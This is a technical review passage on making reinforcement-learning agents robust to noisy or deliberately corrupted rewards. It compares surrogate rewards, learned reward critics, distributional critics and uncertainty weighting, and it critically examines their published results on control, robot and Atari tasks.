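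Wang and colleagues define the mixing weight η in opposite ways in their text and their pseudocode. The form above follows the pseudocode, where η = 1 means using only the surrogate. They used that setting for their published learning curves. A smaller η adds some bias but makes the rewards steadier. In the three-level example, η = 0.5 gives averages of 6 for a true 5 and 7.5 for a true 10. The order is still right, and the variance for a true 5 falls from 150 to 54. Any η above 2/7 would restore the order in this example, but a learner must know C to calculate that threshold.

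### Estimating the confusion matrix

When nobody supplies the error rates, the learner can estimate them from repeated observations, provided that each state and action always has the same true reward:

1. It stores the observed rewards for each state-action pair.
2. Once it has enough, it takes the most frequent level for each pair as that pair's true reward.
3. It counts how often the observed rewards differ from these majority votes, pools the counts over all pairs, and uses the resulting frequencies as its estimate of C.
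4. It computes surrogates from the estimate, and repeats the procedure as new rewards arrive.

Suppose three pairs have ten rewards each, of which 7, 9 and 2 are ones, so the votes are 1, 1 and 0. Among the 20 rewards for the pairs voted 1, four are zeros, so the estimate of q is 0.2. Among the ten for the pair voted 0, two are ones, so the estimate of p is also 0.2. J is then 0.6, and the surrogates are 1.33 and −0.33.

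The method cannot handle true rewards that vary, because an action that succeeds 80% of the time under clean rewards produces the same data as one that always succeeds but whose reward signal has a false-negative rate of 20%.

Voting also underestimates error rates when data are scarce. If a pair has only one reward, that reward always matches the vote. With three rewards per pair and a symmetric error rate of 30%, only 21% of rewards would disagree with the vote on average. If more than half of the rewards are false, the vote picks the wrong level. At p = q = 0.7 with two levels, the learner would mistake true 1s for 0s, estimate both error rates at 30%, and leave the rewards reversed.

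Where a vote is reliable, the winning level already estimates the true reward, so the learner could train on it directly without inverting the matrix, much as it could use the median. The matrix is more useful for rarely visited pairs, because it applies error rates learned from all the others.

Error rates may also change during training. Wang and colleagues tested this in a small task where one state gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. They changed p and q three times over 70,000 steps, keeping both between 0.1 and 0.3. The learner kept only recent rewards, and its estimates followed the changes. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) needs no error rates. It penalises a policy for agreeing too closely with the noisy signal, so that the policy doesn't fit the errors.

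### When the error rates are wrong

If the learner believes the rates are p̂ and q̂, it divides by Ĵ = 1 − p̂ − q̂, and the surrogate averages

(p − p̂)/Ĵ + (J/Ĵ) × r

With two levels, the result is still a shift and a rescaling. The table shows what happens when both true rates are 0.3 but the learner uses a different value.

| Believed p and q | Average for a true 1 | Average for a true 0 | Variance |
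| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 0.45 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 21 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 5.25 |

Underestimating the rates is fairly harmless, because it shrinks the noise as well as the gap between good and bad rewards. Overestimating them makes individual rewards vary widely, which can destabilise training even when the order is right. Once the believed rates add up to more than 1, the surrogate reverses the order and creates the problem it was meant to solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found the same asymmetry while training a language model on mathematics with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. The correction still worked when the assumed noise was too low, but got worse as the assumed noise rose above the true level.

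If the agent can end an episode early, either underestimating or overestimating the error rate can do damage. At a believed rate of 0.1, each step with a true reward of 0 earns an average of 0.25, which encourages the agent to stall. At a believed rate of 0.45, the same step averages −1.5, which encourages the agent to end the episode early.

Underestimates are also riskier with more than two reward levels. In the example with rewards of 0, 5 and 10, suppose the agent estimates that a true 5 appears as a 10 in 10% of cases, when the actual rate is 40%, and its other estimates are correct. It then replaces an observed 5 with 3.33 and an observed 10 with 20. Both actions average exactly 10, and any estimate below 10% would make the agent prefer the worse action.

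### Results on control tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two classic control problems. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 for each step, up to 200 steps. The corruption turns some of these rewards into −1. In Pendulum, the agent tries to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The rewards range from about −16 to 0, and the researchers divided them into 17 levels. The CartPole scores below are averages over five learning algorithms. The Pendulum scores are for DDPG and NAF, two algorithms for continuous actions, and scores closer to 0 are better.

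| Task | Corruption | Undefended | Known rates | Estimated rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 10% | 162 | 166 | 168 |
| CartPole | 30% | 130 | 152 | 158 |
| CartPole | 70% | 23 | 159 | 162 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 10% | −1.03 | −0.87 | −0.90 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 30% | −1.23 | −1.03 | −1.05 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 70% | −8.76 | −1.09 | – |
| Pendulum, NAF | 10% | −4.48 | −0.89 | −1.13 |
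| Pendulum, NAF | 30% | −4.52 | −1.15 | −1.36 |
| Pendulum, NAF | 70% | −7.35 | −2.26 | – |

CartPole's rewards explain the jump at 70%. The average observed reward per step is 0.8 at 10% corruption, 0.4 at 30% and −0.4 at 70%. The agent gains by keeping the pole up while this average is positive, but once it is negative, each extra step lowers the expected total reward, so the undefended agent learns to let the pole fall. The surrogate restores an average of 1 per step, but a much cruder fix, adding 1 to every reward, would also remove the incentive to fail by raising the average at 70% corruption to 0.6.

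The correction's effect varied with the algorithm. At 10% corruption, correcting with known rates lowered the score of ordinary Q-learning from 170 to 166 and that of dueling DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, from 188 to 181. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly keeps the best of a batch of random policies, gained most at 30%, rising from 29 to 86. The paper's table has no scores from training on clean rewards, so the recovered share is uncertain, but CartPole's maximum score of 200 gives a lower bound. At 70%, deep Q-learning scored 17 undefended and 189 with estimated rates, so the recovered share was at least 0.94.

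At a 70% error rate, the CartPole results with estimated rates are hard to reconcile with majority voting. Most observed rewards are then −1, so a majority vote would wrongly give −1 as the true reward. Yet Wang and colleagues report accurate estimates at error rates as high as 90%. The procedure they describe does not explain this, and the learner would need more information, such as being told that most rewards are false.

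The evidence for the method at low noise is stronger on Pendulum, where NAF improved from −4.48 to −0.89 at only 10% corruption. The reason for this improvement is unclear, because the errors were spread at random across all 17 reward levels, and at that rate they should rarely have changed the order of the levels' averages.

The researchers also compared the surrogate with averaging the last 100 rewards. Averaging reduces random noise but not the bias. On CartPole at 70% noise, deep Q-learning scored 16 with averaging, 189 with the surrogate, and 196 with both. Four of the five algorithms did better with the combination at that noise level.

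### Results on Atari games

For the larger tests, Wang and colleagues used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, on Atari video games. They report in the abstract that, over five games, the version that estimates error rates improved on the undefended agent by an average of 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and 80.8% at 30%.

| Corruption and method | Alien | Carnival | Phoenix | MsPacman | Seaquest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
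| 10%, undefended | 1,835 | 1,239 | 4,609 | 1,709 | 849 |
| 10%, known rates | 1,737 | 3,967 | 7,586 | 2,547 | 1,611 |
| 10%, estimated rates | 2,844 | 5,515 | 5,669 | 2,295 | 2,334 |
| 30%, undefended | 538 | 920 | 2,600 | 1,110 | 409 |
| 30%, known rates | 1,669 | 4,220 | 4,172 | 1,470 | 728 |
| 30%, estimated rates | 1,543 | 4,094 | 2,589 | 1,591 | 262 |
| 70%, undefended | 495 | 380 | 127 | 492 | 0 |
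| 70%, known rates | 1,806 | 4,089 | 4,970 | 1,448 | 493 |
| 70%, estimated rates | 1,618 | 4,529 | 2,792 | 1,917 | 329 |

The improvements are increases in the total score over the five games. The published scores give 82.2% at 10%, slightly less than the abstract's figure. Each game counts points differently, so the total depends heavily on a few games. Carnival accounted for about half of the added points at 10% and 70% at 30%. Without it, the improvements would be 46% and 29%.

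At 30%, estimating the rates brought no gain on Phoenix and lowered the score on Seaquest by 36%, while using the known rates improved scores on both games. At 10%, using the known rates lowered the score on Alien by 5%. Estimating the rates is also more questionable in Atari than in a small task, because an agent that sees images rarely sees the same state twice. The researchers treated each batch of 32 adjacent frames as one state, although those frames can have different true rewards.

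In these five games the rewards used for training are 0 and 1, so the correction can only shift and rescale them. The shift more likely explains the gains at 10% and 30%. Most steps in a game earn no points, and at a false-positive rate of 10%, a hundred such steps yield ten observed rewards for doing nothing useful. This gives the undefended agent an incentive to prolong the game instead of scoring, and subtracting p removes that incentive. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

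At a 70% error rate, the total score rose by 757% with known rates and 649% with estimated ones. If the errors were symmetric, J was −0.4, and the undefended agent was learning from rewards that were reversed on average. The published curves for Pong also show this kind of corruption. Pong's rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the symmetric corruption swaps wins and losses at rates from 60% to 90%. The average observed reward is then a negative multiple of the true one, so the undefended agent learns to lose, and the surrogate only has to flip the sign and rescale. Large gains under these conditions are weak evidence that the method helps with milder corruption. Pong is the only Atari game for which the researchers published results from training on clean rewards, so nobody can calculate how much of the lost score the method recovered in the others.

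On CartPole with slight noise, some agents learned faster from surrogate rewards than from the true ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the agent explore more. They suggest that the same effect may explain why agents sometimes scored higher with estimated error rates than with known ones, as they did on Alien, Carnival and Seaquest at 10% noise. More exploration could help an agent that would otherwise settle too early on a mediocre policy, but these results could also be due to chance, since most scores come from only three training runs. The paper does not test agents on clean rewards with zero-mean noise added, which would have separated the two explanations.

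## Replacing the observed reward with a learned prediction

A *reward critic* is a model, usually a neural network, that learns from the agent's own experience to predict the reward from the state and action. The learning algorithm then trains on the prediction instead of the observed reward. The state and action are evidence of whether an observed reward is true. If a walking robot has received about 4 for almost every steady step forward, a reward of 10 for one more such step is probably false. A surrogate reward doesn't use this evidence because it depends only on the observed number, so it treats every observed 10 the same.

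Unlike a trimmed mean or a majority vote, a critic doesn't need many rewards for the same state and action, because a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Each observed reward also shifts the predictions for similar states, so genuine rewards from those states help offset a false one. This pooling causes errors where the true reward changes abruptly between similar states, because the critic may predict a value between the two rewards.

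### Predicting the average reward

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a critic that minimises the squared error between its prediction R̂(s) and the observed reward r. The learner moves its value estimate for a state towards R̂(s) + γV(s′) instead of r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

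The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average observed reward, so the critic reduces noise but keeps any bias. In a small task, the critic can store a separate average for each transition. Averaging N rewards then divides the variance by N. For example, 25 rewards with a standard deviation of 2 give an average with a standard deviation of 0.4. This also makes the learner's updates steadier, unless high rewards strongly tend to come before low-valued states.

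Averaging does not protect against an attacker who shifts rewards in one direction, because the critic learns the distorted average. The agent then makes the same mistakes as an undefended one.

The designer also has to choose the critic's inputs. Some simulated robot tasks penalize heavy motor use, and a critic that sees only the state may be unable to predict that penalty. In Atari games, where the reward depends mostly on the state, Romoff and colleagues found that the state was enough and expected that extra inputs would only make prediction harder.

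They tested the critic with PPO on four simulated robots: Reacher, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They either added Gaussian noise to the rewards or replaced some of them with 0 or with random numbers between −1 and 1. They compared the critic with the better of two baselines, ordinary PPO and a version whose value network also predicted the reward as a side task. The critic improved the score by an average of 84% when random numbers replaced 10% of the rewards, and by 557% when they replaced 40%.

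These percentages are relative to the baseline's lead over a random policy, so they become very large when the baseline has barely learned. At 40% corruption, the improvement was 2,044% on HalfCheetah and averaged 62% on the other three robots. The Atari results are easier to interpret because Romoff and colleagues published the scores. The table shows the scores for A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm, under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, averaged over three runs.

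| Game | Clean-trained | Undefended | With critic | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 252 | 7 | 210 | 0.83 |
| Space Invaders | 630 | 218 | 474 | 0.62 |
| Qbert | 4,540 | 413 | 2,905 | 0.60 |
| BeamRider | 2,152 | 391 | 672 | 0.16 |
| Seaquest | 1,381 | 163 | 321 | 0.13 |
| Pong | 10.0 | −20.5 | −20.3 | 0.00 |

When the rewards were clean, the critic lowered performance by an average of 7.6% on the robots and 8.7% on Atari. It also helped little when the corruption replaced 60% to 80% of the robots' rewards with 0. Romoff and colleagues suspect that the critic learned poorly because so few of its examples had a nonzero reward.

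None of these corruptions changes which policy is best, because Gaussian noise averages to zero and the other two multiply the average reward by a positive constant. The experiments therefore test a critic against noise, but not against the biased rewards that a deliberate attacker would send.

### Predicting the most common reward

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault address bias by having the critic find the most common reward instead of the average. Their distributional reward critic (DRC) works as follows:

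1. It divides the range of rewards into n equal bins and labels each observed reward with its bin.
2. It trains a classifier that takes the state, the action and the next state, and gives a probability for each bin.
3. It takes the bin with the highest probability as the true one.
4. It moves the observed reward into that bin by adding or subtracting a whole number of bin widths, and passes the result to the learner.

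Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 in bins of width 1. One action has a true reward of 7.5 and another has 6.5. An attacker changes 40% of the first action's rewards to 3.5. Their average is then 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.9, so an undefended agent, or one with Romoff and colleagues' critic, prefers the second action. The most common bin for the first action is still 7 to 8. When the DRC receives a 3.5, it adds four bin widths and recovers 7.5, so the agent correctly chooses the first action.

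If the attacker controls 60% of the first action's rewards, 3.5 becomes the most common value. The DRC then lowers the genuine 7.5s to 3.5, which is further from the true value than the plain average of 5.1. If the alternative action is worth 4.5, the agent would choose correctly without the defense but wrongly with it.

A bare majority of genuine rewards may not be enough either, because of how the DRC trains its classifier. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the observed bin. It treats all wrong bins alike. Chen and colleagues multiply it by

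1 + |predicted bin − observed bin| / (n − 1)

and call the result *ordinal cross-entropy*. An observation at the far end of the range from the prediction counts double. This helps the critic notice rare, unusually good rewards early in training, when nearly all rewards are poor. Averaged over 12 corruption settings, the ordinal loss raised the score on HalfCheetah from 852 to 2,127 and on Hopper from 2,199 to 2,678.

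The same weighting also gives false rewards more influence the further they are from the prediction. In the example, the false rewards are four bins from the true one, so each counts 1 + 4/9 = 1.44 times. Their combined weight is 0.4 × 1.44 = 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 of the genuine rewards. If the attacker wrote 0.5 instead of 3.5, the weight would be 0.4 × 1.78 = 0.71, and training would push the critic towards the false bin. Once the prediction switched, the weights would reverse and push it back, so the critic would never settle. With only two reward levels, every observation that disagrees with the prediction counts double, so the genuine share must exceed two thirds for the correct prediction to be stable.

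Genuine rewards must also outnumber false ones in each neighbourhood of states and actions, even if false ones are rare overall. Action evasion, for example, concentrates its penalties on particular actions. If most of the rewards for those actions are false, the critic will learn the penalty as the true reward. An attacker can also make changes too small to move a reward out of its bin, and the DRC passes these on unaltered. Like the median, the most common value can mislead when the true reward is itself random.

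### Choosing the number of bins

The method is exact only if its bins fit the corruption. Suppose rewards from 0 to 10 are divided into five bins of width 2, and the corruption moves a true reward of 4.7 up two bins to 8.7. A critic with the same five bins subtracts 4 and recovers 4.7. A critic with ten bins of width 1 also recovers 4.7, because it subtracts four bin widths. But a critic with four bins of width 2.5 places 8.7 two bins above the true reward, so it subtracts 5 and returns 3.7, an error of 1 that more data would not remove.

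Using more bins usually leaves smaller errors, but the critic has fewer examples per bin and is more likely to fit noise. In a test on Hopper where the corruption used nine bins, the DRC scored best when its number of bins was a multiple of nine.

This number isn't available to a learner under attack, so Chen and colleagues developed a general version, GDRC, that infers it. GDRC trains several critics with different numbers of bins and compares their losses. If 60% of a transition's rewards stay in the true bin and 20% move to each of two other bins, the lowest possible ordinary cross-entropy with all three bins is 0.95. A coarser critic that merges the true bin with one of the false ones can reach 0.50, because it has less to predict. Splitting the three bins further only adds empty bins and leaves the loss at 0.95. The loss should therefore rise with the number of bins until that number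 matches the corruption, then level off. Simulations showed the same pattern for the ordinal loss.

In each training epoch, GDRC goes through the critics in order of size, looks for the first point where the loss grows faster than it did one step earlier, and votes for the critic just before that point. Older votes gradually lose weight, and the critic with the most votes supplies the rewards.

GDRC also estimates the reward range, using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the observed rewards from the latest 20 epochs, which excludes rare extremes. Discarding older rewards matters because an improving policy earns rewards that earlier versions could not. On HalfCheetah with clean rewards, GDRC scored 2,698 with the 20-epoch window and 1,668 when it kept every reward.

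### How much the distributional critic recovered

The main experiments used the same four robots as Romoff and colleagues, again with PPO. Chen and colleagues divided the rewards into 6, 10 or 16 bins and moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the rewards to other bins at random, which makes 48 settings across the four robots. They averaged each score over 50 runs and counted a method as winning or tying if it reached at least 95% of the best score.

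By that measure, the DRC won or tied 44 of the 48 settings. The best baseline, Romoff and colleagues' critic, won or tied 11. The comparison also included ordinary PPO and surrogate rewards with the true confusion matrix. GDRC also won or tied 44, but it was compared with only the two baselines that need no information about the corruption. The HalfCheetah scores with ten bins were as follows.

| Share of rewards moved | Undefended PPO | Average-reward critic | Surrogate, known matrix | DRC | GDRC |
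| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2,522 | 2,625 | 2,196 | 2,739 | 2,528 |
| 30% | 1,803 | 2,211 | 1,522 | 2,705 | 2,399 |
| 50% | 948 | 1,166 | 763 | 2,279 | 2,259 |
| 70% | 102 | 150 | 134 | 1,373 | 1,618 |

PPO scored 2,621 on clean rewards, so at 50% corruption the recovered share was 0.80 for the DRC, 0.78 for GDRC and 0.13 for the average-reward critic. At 70%, GDRC recovered 0.60. At 10% corruption there was little damage to repair, and nine of the average-reward critic's 11 wins and ties came at that level. The recovered share isn't meaningful for Hopper under mild corruption, because PPO scored higher with 10% of rewards corrupted (about 2,700) than with clean rewards (2,123). Chen and colleagues suggest that some noise helps PPO explore.

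These results depend on a kind of corruption that suits the method, in which each reward moves by a whole number of bins and keeps its position within the bin. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 12 in six equal bins, and 70% of them move to a different bin chosen uniformly at random. A true reward of 5.9 then has an average observed reward of 6.74, while a true 6.1 averages only 5.26, so an agent that improves slightly and crosses into the next bin appears to have got worse. A critic that predicts the average learns this false drop. The DRC can undo it because its correction also moves rewards by whole bins.

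Corrupted rewards were also spread at random across the other bins, so the true bin remained the most common in every setting. With six bins and 70% corruption, the true bin keeps 30% of the rewards and each of the others receives 14%. With 16 bins, each of the others receives less than 5%. GDRC's HalfCheetah scores at 70% corruption rose as this gap widened, from 540 with six bins to 1,618 with ten and 2,054 with 16. In a Pendulum test with 17 bins and 90% corruption, the true bin still kept 10% of the rewards, while each of the others received under 6%. The DRC scored −438 in that test, compared with −786 for the undefended agent and about −150 for the DRC at lower levels of corruption. No experiment included an attacker who concentrated false rewards on a single value.

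The advantage was smaller when the corruption was not based on bins. Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise or replaced rewards with random ones, and compared averages for three such corruptions on each of the four robots. GDRC won or tied 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the average-reward critic won or tied seven. The undefended agent often did nearly as well. Under Gaussian noise on HalfCheetah, for instance, it averaged 2,736 and GDRC averaged 2,799.

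The undefended scores also cast doubt on the large gains in Romoff and colleagues' 2018 study. When random numbers between −1 and 1 replaced 40% of HalfCheetah's rewards, Chen and colleagues' PPO agent scored 2,928 and the agent with the average-reward critic scored 2,825. Romoff and colleagues had reported the 2,044% improvement under the same corruption. Chen and colleagues used a different implementation of PPO and trained for two million steps instead of one million. Much of the earlier improvement may therefore be due to a baseline that performed poorly under noise.

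On clean rewards, GDRC did better than PPO on Hopper, slightly better on HalfCheetah and 4% worse on Walker2d, so learning the rewards seems to do little harm to performance when nobody attacks. The extra computation was also modest. A run took 26 minutes with PPO, 30 with the DRC and 34 with GDRC.

### Learned rewards added to the observed one

Some methods keep the observed reward and add a learned one to it. Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, call their version ReLara. It trains two agents together. A policy agent acts in the environment, and a reward agent looks at each state and action and outputs a suggested reward. The policy agent learns from

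observed reward + β × suggested reward

where β is a weight between 0 and 1. The reward agent learns by trial and error too. Its "actions" are the suggested rewards, and its own reward is the one from the environment, so it learns to suggest whatever leads the policy agent to earn more.

ReLara is meant to help with tasks that give almost no feedback. In Ma and colleagues' ten tasks, the agent received a reward only when it achieved the goal, such as pushing a cube to a target. Early in training, the suggested rewards are random and lead the policy agent to try more varied behaviour. Later, they guide it towards the goal. ReLara averaged 58.7 on the cube task, where none of the six baselines exceeded 0.6. On a task where a robot arm must reach a point, PPO did slightly better, with 110 against ReLara's 104. Weighting the suggested rewards by 0.2 or 0.3 often worked best, and larger weights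 could make them outweigh the environment's reward.

Ma and colleagues didn't corrupt any rewards or include an attacker, and the design offers little protection against one. The policy agent receives the observed reward at full weight. If an attacker rewards it for pushing the cube the wrong way, the reward agent receives the same false reward and learns to encourage that behaviour. The suggested rewards also lack the potential-based form that would guarantee the best policy stays the same. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward agent may be redundant or even harmful where the environment gives frequent, informative rewards.

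The earlier *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) also addresses sparse rewards with a second agent, which chooses the states in which to add a reward. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises ReLara for needing more training because it relies on a separate agent. In their survey of attacks and defences, Wu and colleagues describe ReLara's benefits for sparse rewards but list it among the attacks on the reward function, although it has no attacker.

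## Giving suspect samples less weight

A reward critic needs enough genuine rewards from similar states to outweigh the false ones, and it may not have enough where the agent has little experience. *Uncertainty weighting* addresses this by giving a sample less influence when there is little other relevant data.

### Where a false reward does most harm

Suppose an agent has tried a common action 400 times and a rare one 16 times, receiving 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The common action has succeeded 200 times and the rare one four times, so their averages are 0.5 and 0.25. An attacker then changes ten of the rare action's zeros to ones, so the corruption level ζ is 10. This raises the rare action's average to 14/16, or 0.875, whereas the same change to the common action would raise its average to only 0.525.

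A cautious learner might subtract 1/√N, roughly the random error in an average of N rewards, from each average before comparing them. That gives 0.45 for the common action and 0.625 for the rare one, so the rare action still wrongly ranks higher. The subtraction lowers the rare action's average by 0.25, but the attacker can shift it by ζ/N, or 0.625. The attacker's shift can exceed the amount subtracted whenever N is below ζ², which in this example means for any action tried fewer than 100 times.

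### The weight

A learner usually fits its value function f by minimising the sum of squared errors over all samples. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, divide each squared error by a number σ², which is at least 1:

minimise Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − rᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is the state and action of sample i, and rᵢ is its observed reward. When actions have later consequences, the estimated value of the next state is added to rᵢ. He and others had introduced the technique in 2022 for rewards that are a linear function of known features. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, adapted it to fixed datasets, with the weight

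σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α)

where α is a tuning parameter and uᵢ is the uncertainty of the sample. The uncertainty is the largest value, over all pairs of candidate value functions f and f′, of

|f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ)| / √(λ + Σⱼ (f(zⱼ) − f′(zⱼ))² / σⱼ²)

where λ is a positive constant. The numerator is the disagreement between the two functions at this sample, and the denominator measures their disagreement over the whole dataset. The ratio is large if two functions can nearly agree on the rest of the data and still differ here. The online version compares the current best fit with the other functions that remain plausible.

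The offline formula for uᵢ contains no rewards, so this method reduces the influence of every scarce sample, whether its reward is true or false. Outlier rejection instead discards a reward because its value looks odd.

### Computing the weights

Each uncertainty depends on all the weights, and each weight depends on an uncertainty. An online learner avoids this circle by setting a sample's weight once, on arrival, from the samples before it. With a fixed dataset, the learner has to iterate:

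1. It sets every σ² to 1.
2. It computes u for every sample from the current values of σ².
3. It sets each σ² to the larger of 1 and u/α.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no σ² more than doubles in a round.

The values of σ² never fall between rounds and are bounded above, so the procedure stops. Each value is then at least half of what the formula requires.

In a table with one entry per action, two candidate functions can agree on every action but one. If values lie between 0 and 1 and λ is small enough to ignore, u is then 1/√(N/σ²). The table below shows the calculation for the two actions with α = 1/ζ = 0.1.

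| | Common action | Rare action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples | 400 | 16 |
| Uncertainty with equal weights | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| σ² after round 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| σ² after round 2 | 1 | 3.95 |
| Final uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In round 1, the rare action's σ² grows by a factor of 2.5, so the learner runs another round. The 16 samples now count as 16/2.5 = 6.4, which raises the uncertainty to 0.40 and σ² to 3.95. This time σ² grew by a factor of only 1.6, so the procedure stops, and the 16 samples count as about four. Subtracting the final uncertainty from the poisoned average gives 0.875 − 0.50 = 0.38. The common action scores 0.45, so the learner correctly chooses it.

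The rare action's average is still 0.875 because all 16 samples have the same weight. Here the defence works by raising the learner's uncertainty about that average. With more rounds, the uncertainty would approach 1/(αN) = 0.625, which equals the shift that ten false rewards can cause. In a model that shares parameters between actions, the weights also change the fit, because scarce samples have less influence on the predictions for other actions.

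This caution hurts performance when nobody attacks. If the 14 successes were genuine, the weights would be the same as under attack, and the learner would pass over an action that succeeds about 88% of the time. A larger α reduces both this harm and the protection. In this example, weighting has no effect once α reaches 0.25, and below 0.05 it also affects the common action.

### Adding the corruption instead of multiplying it

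An online learner can collect more data, so it adds the uncertainty to each action's estimate instead of subtracting it. It then takes the action with the highest total. If an attacker makes a good action look bad early on, the added uncertainty keeps the learner trying that action until genuine rewards correct the estimate.

Ye and colleagues measure *regret*, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always following the best policy. An unweighted learner must widen its margin of error for every action to allow for corruption, even for an action with thousands of samples, which gives a regret bound of order ζ√T. With weights, the wider margin applies only where data are scarce. In the tabular case, the uncertainty at the nth try of an action is roughly the larger of 1/√n and ζ/n. Over T tries, the first sums to about √T and the second to about ζ, ignoring constants and logarithms,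 so the regret is of order √T + ζ.

For T = 10,000 and ζ = 50, the unweighted bound is 5,000 and the weighted bound is 150, or average losses of 0.5 and 0.015 per round. At ζ = 100, the weighted bound is 200, but the unweighted bound is 10,000, which guarantees nothing if the loss per round is at most 1. The comparison may exaggerate the gain, because the margin that Ye and colleagues derive for unweighted regression grows as √ζ. This seems to imply a regret of order √(ζT), or about 707 for ζ = 50, which is still well above 150. For linear rewards, the weighted bound is close to the best any algorithm can achieve.

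The learner needs to know ζ to set α. If it uses a guess that is at least as large as the true value, the guess replaces ζ in the bound. If the guess is too low, the bound grows in proportion to T, which is too large to be useful. Guessing √T is a reasonable compromise, because it preserves the usual √T rate on clean data and covers any corruption up to that level. With T = 10,000, the guess is 100 and the bound is 200. A wrapper by Wei and others (2022) removes the need to know ζ, but only against a weaker attacker who must choose the corruption before seeing the agent's action.

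These results do not provide a guarantee for neural networks. The proofs assume that the chosen class of functions can represent the true values and that the learner can find the best weighted fit. Computing the exact uncertainty requires searching over pairs of functions, which is impractical for a large network. The full bound also multiplies ζ by the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest sequence of samples in which a learner could still mispredict each one after seeing those before it. For a linear function, it is about the number of features. If it were 100, the corruption term in the example would be 5,000 instead of 50. Ye and colleagues give linear and quadratic functions as examples with manageable dimensions, but a large network's could be far higher.

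### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience. If an attacker has poisoned the few records of an action, the agent cannot try that action to collect more. It therefore subtracts the uncertainty from its estimates, as in the two-action example, and avoids actions that the data barely cover.

The first guarantee in Ye and colleagues' offline paper requires the dataset to cover only the states and actions that the best policy would visit. The weights still appear in that bound. To remove them, Ye and colleagues assume that any two candidate functions that differ somewhere also differ noticeably on the data as a whole. The constant C measures how well this assumption holds. In the tabular case, C is the share of the data belonging to the rarest state-action pair. With n recorded episodes, the loss due to corruption is then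 of order ζ/(Cn).

If ζ = 50, n = 10,000 and the rarest pair accounts for 10% of the data, this term is 0.05 on a scale where the highest possible return is 1. If the rarest pair accounts for 1%, the term is 0.5. For linear problems, no algorithm can make this loss grow more slowly with ζ or shrink faster with n. An earlier offline method by Zhang and others (2022) had a corruption term proportional to √(ζ/n), which shrinks more slowly as n grows, although their attacker altered the data after collection instead of during it.

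The practical algorithm, UWMSG, adds weights to an existing offline method called MSG. It trains ten Q-networks and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of their predictions. It multiplies this standard deviation by μ, which plays the role of 1/α, and limits the result to between 1 and 10 to get σ. It then divides each squared error by σ², so an error can keep as little as a hundredth of its usual weight. This formula for σ comes from the paper's appendix. The main text instead sets σ² to the larger of 1 and the standard deviation, without a multiplier.

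Ye and colleagues tested the method on recorded data from three simulated robots. In the random attack, they replaced 20% or 30% of the rewards with numbers drawn uniformly at random from −30 to 30. In the attack they call adversarial, they reversed the sign of 10% or 20% of the rewards and multiplied those rewards by 3 or 5. The scores are true returns, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Attack on rewards | MSG, unweighted | UWMSG, weighted |
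| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 4,340 | 7,300 |
| HalfCheetah | Adversarial | 243 | 1,017 |
| Walker2d | Random | 539 | 2,190 |
| Walker2d | Adversarial | 606 | 1,433 |
| Hopper | Random | 1,600 | 2,021 |
| Hopper | Adversarial | 651 | 751 |

Weighting raised the average of these six scores by 84%. The 104% gain that the paper emphasizes also covers attacks on the environment's dynamics. The largest gain in points, on HalfCheetah under random corruption, is weak evidence for weighting because two other unweighted methods scored 7,128 and 7,358 there. But those methods failed in the other five tests, scoring below 200.

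The researchers chose μ from five values, separately for each task and attack. MSG has no such setting, so the weighted method had an extra chance to fit each test. A defender without true rewards could not easily repeat that tuning. All tests used ten networks, so the effect of the ensemble's size is unknown. The comparison includes no training on clean data, so it doesn't show how much of the lost performance weighting recovers, or how much weighting reduces performance when nobody attacks.

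Both attacks pick the rewards to corrupt at random, so neither exploits scarce data. On average, they also leave the best policy unchanged, because they only multiply the mean reward by a positive number. If 20% of rewards are multiplied by −3, the mean reward is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 times the true mean. Under the random attack, it is 0.7 or 0.8 times the true mean. Like Romoff and colleagues' experiments, these tests measure resistance to noise, not to the targeted attack the theory was designed for.

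### Robust IQL

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* that robustness to corrupted data depends heavily on the base algorithm. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values from the dataset, then trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than average. False rewards can change which recorded actions the policy prefers, but the policy never searches for new actions with mistakenly high values. When the researchers replaced the imitation step with a direct search for high-valued actions, performance under mixed corruption fell almost to zero.

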